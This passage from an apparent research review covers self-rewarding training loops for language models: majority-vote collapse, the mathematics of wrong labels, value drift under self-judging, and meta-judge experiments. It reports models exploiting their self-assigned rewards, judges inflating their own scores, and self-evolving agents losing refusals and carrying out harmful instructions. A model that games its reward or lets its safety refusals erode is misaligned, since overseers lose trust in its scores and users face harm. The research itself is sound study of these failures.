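Whether majority voting helped depended heavily on the model's earlier training. In the same study, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved reliably with voting. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct got worse on mathematics while its reward rose. Voting did help the Llama base model after it was fine-tuned on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, but not after it was fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions. Further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the reasoning examples but couldn't replace them.

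Models differ consistently enough that He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a measurement. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of a model's self-assigned rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. Finding the point of collapse by this definition requires comparing the rewards with an answer key, although He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no true answers, which holds only for the training itself.

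### What happens to a single problem

Average accuracy can't show whether a loop corrects mistakes or only makes the model more confident. He et al. therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH, one at a time, for 100 updates each. The reward was the average log-probability per token. After every update, they checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by choosing the most probable token at each step.

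In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. This is roughly what the sharpening theorem predicts for majority voting, although this reward isn't a vote. In the other three runs, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The change in those three runs depended on which of the eight sampled solutions earned the highest reward. In the two runs that corrected an error, the top-reward solution was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. In the run that introduced an error, the top-reward solution alternated between right and wrong.

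Training on one problem can still correct the model's answer to another. The same team took six problems on which the highest-scoring solution was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. In every case the model became more confident in an error, yet its answers to two problems it hadn't trained on went from wrong to right. Self-reward had already corrected these same two problems in the earlier runs, so they weren't typical. On such problems, a general increase in confidence is enough to make the model give a correct answer that it already somewhat favors.

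A larger experiment used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels matched the true answer, but accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved. Some of this gain may not come from voting, because earlier work found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Why wrong votes can push in the right direction

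Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that learning from wrong labels is easier to explain if the effect of a label depends on all the others in the batch. Each problem produces a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and the update adds these gradients together. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other problems' gradients accounted for the rest.

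A wrong label therefore does lasting damage only if other wrong labels push in the same direction. Let $B$ vectors have a typical length $s$, and let $\bar\rho$ measure how well they line up on average. The length of their sum satisfies

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,s^2\,\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big).$$

If the vectors have no common direction, $\bar\rho$ is zero and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, because most of the pushes cancel. If they share even a weak direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$. Wilson and colleagues apply this both to the correct gradients and to the errors that wrong votes add. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the problems has a wrong label, the sideways error relative to the correct update is

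$$R_\perp = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}},$$

where the subscript $e$ refers to the errors and $g$ to the correct gradients. As an example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and correct gradients have the same typical length, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | Sideways error if errors share no direction | Sideways error if $\rho_e$ is also 0.02 |
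|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 35% |
| 2,560 | 8% | 31% |
| 25,600 | 2% | 30% |

Larger batches remove the first kind of error but not the second. The structure of the errors matters more than their number.

Measurements on five Qwen and Llama models support the account. At the start of training, the errors from majority voting aligned with one another no better than the gradients of a random reward did, while the correct gradients shared a direction. On every model, the expected update from votes pointed the same way as the expected update from true answers, with an estimated cosine of about 1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update was expected to raise the true reward on 82% of them.

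Reward errors distorted the training update much more when they followed a common rule than when they were random. Starting from correct rewards for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers flipped about 20% of them at random, and the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one stayed at 1. When they instead flipped the same share by penalizing the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 31% flipped this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. A learned reward model scored 0.98, slightly below 1, because it preferred certain kinds of response on every problem.

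Rahman and colleagues found something similar in full training runs. They replaced true labels with the wrong answer each model gave most often. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models got clearly worse once half were wrong.

A good first update also doesn't guarantee a successful training run. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the votes and the true answers gave the same initial direction, but the same model failed under majority voting in the runs by Rahman and colleagues. The studies used different training problems, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

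Wilson and colleagues found that the two kinds of training gave different results within 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, on a 500-problem test from MATH.

| Measure | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| The majority of 64 answers | +2.6 | +9.9 |

Training on majority votes improved single answers almost as much as training on true labels did, but it improved the majority answer much less. Most of the gain therefore came from the model giving the majority's answer more consistently. Training on votes also corrected the majority answer on 13 of the 66 hardest test problems where it was originally wrong, about three times as many as new samples alone would have changed.

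The errors from successive steps weren't fully independent either. Over nine steps they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would have, though much more slowly than the correct signal. A small error shared across steps could matter over the hundreds of steps before collapse, but these runs were too short to test that.

The study also found a drawback to fixed labels. Votes by the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as votes by the current one but produced far less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues nevertheless reached similar accuracy with fixed labels over a longer run. A plausible explanation is that training on fixed labels is slower but fails later.

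### Small sets of problems are safer

He and colleagues found that more training data made the loop less stable. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest slightly more than once. Sets of 128 or fewer stayed stable, while sets of 512 or more led to exploitation. In three repeats with different random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

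This makes it fairly safe for a model to train on a small set of unlabelled test problems before answering them. Training on the 40 problems of an AMC test improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME without collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on 30 AIME problems. They suggest that the model's answers to so few problems soon become unanimous, and the advantages then fall to zero. With a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its answers still differ, so training continues to push them toward agreement. Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the trained model's KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

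### How problems pull one another into collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this dependence on size into a mathematical model. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$. The quantity $z_i$ depends partly on weights that affect only that problem and partly on one shared weight that moves every answer the same way. In a language model, the shared part could be a preferred number or a habit of formatting. With three samples per vote, a problem's average push towards its own majority is

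$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push is positive if + is ahead and negative if − is ahead. Averaged over many steps of size $\eta$, each problem then moves according to

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared weight and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The weights for one problem learn only when that problem comes up, which explains the factor $1/N$. The shared weight learns from every problem.

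Suppose half the problems favour + at 60% and half favour − at 60%. Their pushes cancel, so the shared weight stays still. If chance then shifts everything a little towards +, the first half might favour + at 65% and the second favour − at only 55%. The pushes are now 0.068 towards + and 0.025 towards −, so the shared weight moves further towards + and the imbalance grows.

When the model is confident, the imbalance shrinks instead of growing. If both halves start at 90% and the same shift takes them to 92% and 88%, the pushes are 0.062 towards + and 0.080 towards −. The change from growing to shrinking happens at about 79%.

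Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem becomes more confident at a speed proportional to $1/N$, and the shared imbalance grows only while the problems are still uncertain. More problems leave it more time. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]},$$

where $a$ is the initial size of each $z_i$, $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$, and $\Lambda_c$ is about 2.6 in simulations. If every problem starts at 62% and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulated transition came at 536. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the number to about 130. The resemblance to the threshold in the experiments on Qwen means little, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ for that model.

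A partial test used a small Transformer that learned to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum, first from a few labelled examples and then from its own votes. It never collapsed when its design ruled out any shared push towards one answer. Restoring a shared push made it collapse, and a strong push did so in nearly every run. This is good evidence that a shared push causes collapse in that network.

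Predictions of when collapse would occur were much weaker. The best predictor, calculated from the network before self-training, correctly predicted whether it would collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One type of network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because the links between problems change as a network learns. The study included no pretrained language models.

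Ding also added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. This kept the Transformer from giving the same answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it adopted an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often. Checking that the model's answers remained varied would have missed this failure.

The theory and the measurements by Wilson and colleagues lead to different advice about data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, since errors might accumulate if the same problems keep returning. In the runs by He and colleagues, the safest sets were the ones repeated most often. Repetition may let training on a small set settle before a shared error grows, while variety helps mistakes in the early updates cancel out. No experiment has varied repetition and variety separately at the scale where collapse occurs.

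### When the model checks its answers in words

Votes and confidence scores differ from the written verdicts in the loop by Yuan and colleagues, but one experiment by He and colleagues used a more similar reward. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether the solution was correct. This verdict supplied the reward.

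For two Qwen3 base models, this worked much better than a reward for confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the models began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The true success rate rose throughout. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% on the puzzles. It succeeded with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base model of the same size succeeded with only one.

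This is evidence that a loop can recover from early exploitation. Countdown is a favourable case, though, because checking a sum is far easier than finding one. Self-judging did not produce a similar gain in Zhou's loop, where the models had to answer without written reasoning. A model's verdict is most useful when the model can do a calculation that would expose the error.

### From right answers to values

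He et al. exclude general self-rewarding methods, such as Yuan et al.'s, from their analysis, so their claim that every internal reward eventually fails doesn't cover written verdicts on open-ended answers. Their runs also used mostly small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their most transferable finding is that a self-assigned reward can track quality for hundreds of steps and then diverge from it.

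In mathematics, a developer can use a few known answers to detect when that happens and stop. The same check works for some questions about values. If a user insists that 7 times 8 is 54, a model that agrees is flattering the user and is also wrong, so checking the arithmetic can expose the flattery. But there is no answer key for how bluntly to criticise a friend's business plan, or how much risk to recommend. If a model came to give everyone the same cautious advice, its answers would agree perfectly and earn a full reward, just like those of the model that answered 0.

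The favourable results on wrong votes depend on errors that differ from problem to problem, as arithmetic slips usually do. A preference for flattery or caution affects many prompts in the same direction, so it resembles the flips that followed a common rule, and larger batches would not cancel it. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect votes to fail where a misconception is widely shared.

Values may also start without the balance that Ding's model assumes. Suppose the model leans slightly towards agreeing with the user on 70% of prompts and equally slightly towards disagreeing on the other 30%. The average push is then 0.4 times that of a single prompt, so the process can start without a chance imbalance. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the set has more than 250 prompts, the shared push outweighs the individual push of each prompt on which the model would have disagreed, and those prompts start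 moving towards agreement from the first step.

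## Training loops where a value is measured every round

Helpfulness scores and answer keys can show that a loop has gone wrong, but they don't track a value directly. That requires training a model on its own verdicts and scoring a trait after every round, which almost nobody has done. The closest experiment is the small July 2026 project that gave models a preference for risky gambles. An experiment on moral arguments uses a judge that shares the policy's weights, but it tests moral judgement only before and after training. The other training studies below track a trait, but either no judge selects the data or the reward is for something other than the trait, such as mathematics.

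### Selecting for risk

One researcher ran the gambling project over five weeks with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned a model either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model was then fine-tuned on those two with supervised learning. The judge varied across experiments and was sometimes an unmodified base model, so not all of these loops are strictly self-judging.

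Counting risky choices gave the value for the gambling models. For the insecure-code models, the frozen base model gave a score from 0 to 1 to answers about the model's own coding habits. Two further numbers, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over prompts, describe the six candidates:

- *Spread* is the standard deviation of their value scores. If three answers gamble and three don't, the spread is 0.5. If all six do the same thing, it is 0.
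- *Agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value scores. It is 1 if preference rises exactly in line with the value, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the judge consistently prefers the opposite.

### Two equations from population genetics

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Let $z_i$ be the trait of individual $i$, $w_i$ the number of its descendants, and $\Delta z_i$ the difference between its descendants and itself. The average then changes by

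$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,z_i)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_i\,\Delta z_i]}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of imperfect copying. In the loop, $w_i$ is 1 for the two answers the judge keeps and 0 for the other four, so its average is one third. Suppose three of the six answers are gambles and the judge keeps two of them. The covariance is then one sixth, and dividing it by one third gives 0.5. This equals the difference between the average value of the kept answers, 1, and the average of all six, 0.5. Biologists call this difference the selection differential, $S$.

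The breeder's equation says how much of the differential reaches the next generation:

$$R=h^2S.$$

$R$ is the response to selection, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres more than the herd average, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation gives about 3 litres more than that average. The gambling project in effect sets $h^2$ to 1, so the model's next value should equal the average value of the answers it trained on.

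It also estimates the differential as spread times agreement. Suppose the candidates have an average value of 0.50, a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.40. The predicted value after one round is

$$0.50+0.30\times0.40=0.62.$$

In general, the differential should also include a factor for how strict the selection is. The judge keeps the two highest-rated of six answers. In six draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest 0.64, so the factor is their average, about 0.95. This is close enough to 1 to leave out, since including it would change the prediction only from 0.62 to 0.61. The factor would be 1.27 if the loop kept only the best answer and 0.70 if it kept the best three.

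The product of spread and agreement, like the covariance between score and trait, is zero if the judge has no preference or the candidates don't differ. If the judge has a preference but the candidates don't differ, the value may move as soon as the answers vary again. The researcher saw this in a run whose candidates had become nearly identical. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the judge's preference then moved a value that had been stuck. This was a single run, but it suggests that a flat line on a graph can't establish stability unless the candidates still differ.

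### How good the forecasts were

Across 340 rounds, the average value of the kept answers predicted the next measured value with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. This prediction uses no fitted parameters, so fitting can't explain its advantage. However, it requires knowing which answers the judge kept, so the test mainly checks whether the model copies the answers it is trained on. The error is also large, at about 63% of the value's average change per round.

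The product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection differential over 367 rounds. Some of that fit is guaranteed, because agreement is calculated from the same judge scores used to select the surviving answers.

A harder test used only first-round measurements to predict a whole run. The researcher held spread, agreement and the make-up of the candidate pool at their first-round levels and applied the rule repeatedly. The average error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 when predicting no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

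A prediction of no change is an easy baseline for the forecast to beat, because the researcher set up these loops to produce change. Final values had a standard deviation of 0.370, compared with 0.29 for values spread evenly over the whole scale, so many runs probably ended near one extreme or the other. Simply predicting the extreme that the judge favoured might also have done well.

Adding random noise to the measurement, the judge's choices and the training made the simulated runs behave much like the real ones. The simulated runs reversed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for the real runs. The forecast bands were slightly too wide: those meant to contain 80% of final values contained 89%.

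Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it evaluates, and training keeps changing those answers. This explains the runs that differed only by random seed but went in opposite directions. Their agreement drifted after the first round, and a forecast that held agreement constant could not account for that drift. A developer could use first-round measurements to identify a likely direction, but would still have to measure the value in later rounds.

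The project tested only two dispositions, in short loops, on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. One disposition is only a self-description, and a model might call its code insecure while writing secure code, or the reverse. The models also trained only on the kept answers. DPO also pushes a model away from the rejected answers, so it could move a value beyond the average of the kept ones, and the assumption that $h^2$ is 1 might fail.

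### When winners and losers hold the same opinions

Bhatia and colleagues studied ordinary post-training to find out which stage gives a model the opinions it expresses. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at successive points in training. GPT-4o classified five answers to each question as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

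Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the probability that Llama 3 3B would give a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The model's opinions therefore came largely from the example answers it was trained on.

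Preference training usually changed stances less. DPO with UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. On climate change, PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, raised support by 0.20, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised it by 0.27. Both shifts are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of preference training minimal, which describes DPO better than the other two methods they tried.

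They attribute the generally small changes to standard preference datasets, where the winning and losing answers express nearly the same opinions, which gives little signal for favouring one opinion over another. This corresponds to an agreement near zero in the gambling project. When they built a dataset whose winning and losing answers differed in values, preference training reshaped the model's opinions.

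A newer result from another model fits this explanation. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO, so preference training can reverse part of what fine-tuning instilled. They used only the preference data, and the activity it produced inside the model, to predict which values DPO would change. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

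None of this is a self-judging loop, because the examples and preferences existed before training began and the trained model neither wrote nor judged the data for a later round. The comparison still matters because a loop such as that of Yuan and colleagues begins with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, which may set many of the opinions that later rounds preserve or change. Before each later round, a researcher could check whether the judge's chosen and rejected answers differ in any of these opinions.

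### Moral arguments judged by their own writer

*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a true self-judging loop, in which the judge and the policy share weights and both change at every training step. The Google DeepMind team took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and went through the resulting 780 prompts twice. The team then tested the model on outside benchmarks.

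| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a difficult dilemma changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive but did not get better at judging the cases. It still sided with the narrator nearly half the time, a form of flattery, and its accuracy on fables fell by more than chance would explain. The model itself scored the answers for indirectness and framing. Those scores alone would be weak evidence, but when a larger frozen model, Gemma-4 31B, rescored the same answers, its scores changed in the same directions.

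Training changed the style of the arguments much as expected from the selection rule. The team counted 101 features of the writing and measured how strongly each was linked to a higher reward. Words such as "must" and "should" had the strongest link, and their use rose sharply between the first and second pass through the dilemmas. Half of the features that changed reliably had a clear link to the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. But bullet points spread even though they were linked to a slightly lower reward, so selection by the judge doesn't explain every change.

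The team also tested whether the judge's standard had changed. They gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. On the pairs the judge could decide both before and after training, it picked the argument people preferred 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. But the share of pairs it could not decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its verdict changed when the order of the arguments was reversed.

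The same weights became less sensitive to order when answering dilemmas but more sensitive to it when judging arguments, so sharing weights doesn't force the two roles to change together. The judge's standard stayed stable in cases where it still reached a verdict, but there were fewer of these cases. A longer run might leave it with little useful signal, though two passes are too few to tell.

Much of the gain in consistency did not require training. When the team put four chosen example answers into the prompt, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of swaps and sided with the narrator less often, in 26.8% of cases. This version would have ranked highest on consistency alone, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, far more often than the trained model.

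### Traits that pass from model to model without a judge

Roe and colleagues followed traits over more rounds, but their training did not use verdicts. In their experiments with supervised fine-tuning, each cycle trained the original model afresh on text from the previous cycle's model, so a trait could carry over only through that text. Traits usually stayed stable or faded. With enough training examples, a mystical and effusive tone lasted for 20 cycles without getting stronger.

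Traits did grow in some runs with very small datasets. After 24 seed examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew when the model trained on 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Models that trained on free-standing documents instead of conversations amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 trials. Training on a model's own output in this way seems to lose as much of a trait as it preserves, which is mildly reassuring about models that learn from text by earlier models.

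The results with DPO were less reassuring. Roe and colleagues took the winning answers from the latest model and the losing answers from the original one, so every pair favoured whatever had changed since the start. Some traits rose to their maximum in the loops that built on the previous model, where the answers remained fairly coherent but the sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared, and in the one setting where it remained, it stopped after the second cycle.

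Loops like that of Yuan and colleagues also build on the previous model, so they partly resemble the condition in which traits grew. But in those loops, the winning and losing responses both come from the current model. The DPO experiments therefore show what happens under a steady preference for the newest behaviour, but not how often a real judge has that preference.

Other loops without a judge have moved values in different directions. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-2, a small, older model, became more politically biased as it trained on its own political articles. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), chains of models wrote political tweets for up to 20 generations, each learning from the tweets of earlier ones. The proportion of neutral tweets rose, as the models stayed on political subjects but avoided strong positions.

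*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) used an automatic classifier to track toxic language as models retrained on model output. Toxicity fell for models that used beam search, a method that looks for highly probable sentences, because their output was already less toxic than the original data. By contrast, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a widening gap between men and women in how accurately models recognised a person's occupation from a biography. Over repeated training on synthetic text, the gap generally grew before MMLU scores fell much. In a comparison run on human-written text, it stayed between about 11 and 13.

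These results can all hold because repeated training need not have one typical effect on values. In each case, the output differed from the original data in some respect, and the next model learned from that difference. The gender result also shows that bias can grow before general ability drops, so a developer can't rely on that drop as a warning.

### Refusals lost while learning something else

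Several teams have measured models' safety during training on problems the models generated themselves. The reward in these loops depends on whether the model solves its tasks and doesn't involve harmful requests.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) trained three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters using two methods. One was Absolute Zero, in which a single model invents and solves coding tasks, and the answers are checked by running the code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also used Absolute Zero and tested safety every ten steps. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Qwen3-8B wrote questions and another answered them, and each learned from the other's results.

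| Study | Length | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 500 steps | Refusals of 520 harmful requests | Fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% |
| Shao and colleagues | 200 steps | Safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | Clear downward trend |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 rounds | Harmfulness under attack, from 1 to 5 | Rose from 3.6 to 4.1 |

Liu and colleagues' figures are the most informative because their models had learned to refuse before the loop began. Refusals fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and then levelled off. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on base models, which have had little safety training to lose, but they found similar losses in other systems. After training on its own practice tasks, a model that operates a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

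A biased judge can't easily explain these losses. When the reward comes from running the code, it is correct, and an accurate judge would have given the same verdicts. More likely, the tasks and the refusals depend on some of the same weights, so training on code or mathematics also changes how the model responds to harmful requests. The proofs about sharpening leave out this kind of spread from one prompt to another. Earlier research had also found that fine-tuning on harmless human-written data can weaken refusals. To isolate the effect of self-generated tasks, researchers would need to train the same models for as long on ordinary problems with human-written answers.

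Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by keeping part of the model's internal activity close to its starting pattern. They identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalized changes only in those features. They report that this preserved more safety than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability. They prove that refusals will change little if the penalty stays small, but the proof can't guarantee that the chosen features account for every way the model can produce a refusal.

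Wang and colleagues make the broadest claim. They argue that no isolated system can keep improving itself and also stay safe. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If $\pi^*$ stands for ideal safe behaviour and $\Theta_t$ for the state of the system after round $t$, then

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A system without outside contact can't learn anything new about what people consider safe.

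However, the inequality allows the information to stay constant forever. A system that keeps a frozen judge trained on human rankings also keeps all the information in that judge. The model's behaviour can become safer without new information if the judge can detect harmful answers that the policy still produces. The title's claim that safety is "always vanishing" goes well beyond the inequality, which only limits what an isolated loop can learn about safety.

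A second part of their argument, that training maintains only the behaviour that appears in the data, is stronger. Suppose a model meets one kind of dangerous request in one of every 10,000 samples, and each round uses 1,000 samples. About 90% of rounds will contain no example, so nothing in those rounds directly preserves the right response. The model could plausibly lose rare but important behaviour this way, though the loss is not inevitable.

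Their measurements add limited support. Under an attack that adds optimized text to 50 harmful requests, the model already scored 3.6 out of 5 for harmfulness at the start, so it had little resistance to lose. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell. A version that stored conversation summaries in memory, instead of updating weights by reinforcement learning, became vulnerable to attack more slowly but lost truthfulness faster.

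### Stated values and changed behaviour

Models can also revise their own instructions while their weights stay fixed, as in SAHOO. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations and then either adopted it or stopped. In each of the 54 runs, the model was told to improve itself, told to make itself happier, or given no particular goal.

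Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and lasted through the revisions, including one GPT-4o run that the researcher extended to 101 versions. The exact wording kept changing. The models differed more in when they stopped. Both Claude models said they were finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine.

Stroganov points out that this measures the wording of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies that had helped. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. A model's behaviour could change this much even if the word "honesty" stayed in its instructions through a hundred revisions, so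 a test of value stability has to sample behaviour.

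## Experiments that change the judge or add outside information

Self-judging loops often improve a model for a while and then stall or make it worse. Several teams have tried to prevent this by training the judge, slowing it down or changing which answers it compares, none of which gives the loop new information about which answers are good. Other experiments add such information, usually as a few known answers. Comparing the two kinds of experiment helps show whether a loop fails because of how it runs or because its judge lacks information.

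### Judging the judgements

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model got no further training as a judge after the seed stage. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by giving the model a third role. As the *meta-judge*, the model reads two written judgements of the same answer and decides which applies the scoring rubric better. A round with Llama 3 8B Instruct has five steps.

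1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. The average is the answer's score.
2. For each prompt, a high-scoring answer becomes the winner and a low-scoring one the loser.
3. The procedure picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares its judgements in pairs, in both orders.
4. Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn those comparisons into a ranking. The best and worst judgements form a training pair of their own.
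5. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgements together.

The second step also limits answer length. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as nearly the best, and the shortest of these wins. The loser is the longest answer in a similar band at the bottom. With scores from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ at 0.1, the threshold is 4.8, so a short answer that scores 4.8 beats a long one that scores 5.

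The comparison run was an ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same kind of length control. Both runs started from a model that had learned from human-ranked answers how to judge, and neither received outside information after that. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Self-judged rounds | Ordinary loop | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
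| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters in both loops, and neither loop declined in the third round, which supports the view that the decline in other studies was avoidable. The benefit of the meta-judge is less certain. The two loops were almost level after three rounds, and the four-point gap in the last round comes from one run of each, with a sampling error of about 1.7 points per figure. The meta-judge run also used stronger length control in the last round ($\rho$ of 0.4 against 0.1). On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of about two points.

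There is little sign that the judge ended up better. When each model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5% of the time after four rounds with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled in advance, agreement was 57.4% with the meta-judge and 53.0% without it, a difference of about eight pairs. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds.

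Meanwhile, the judge began scoring more generously. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. Training on those choices teaches the judge to give higher scores. Its average score for answers by the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Since the same model wrote the answers, the increase must have come from the judge.

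Scores that crowd towards the maximum are harder to tell apart, though a uniform rise in scores would do no harm. The judge partly offset this crowding by giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement it read first, and the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Like the judge, the meta-judge was unchecked, so it could amplify its own bias.

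But an outside judge doesn't always improve results. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, to choose the winning answers for one round, the win rate fell to 24.6%. They suspect the model favoured long answers.

### Trusting the labels less when successive models disagree

If two versions of a model rank the same answers differently, at least one of the rankings is unreliable, and *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such disagreement as a warning sign. Because small models often write poor verdicts, CREAM instead scores each answer by how much more probable it has become since the original model. DICE's score is similar but measures the change only since the previous round.

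The current model and the one before it each rank the same $N$ answers to a prompt. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, compares them pair by pair:

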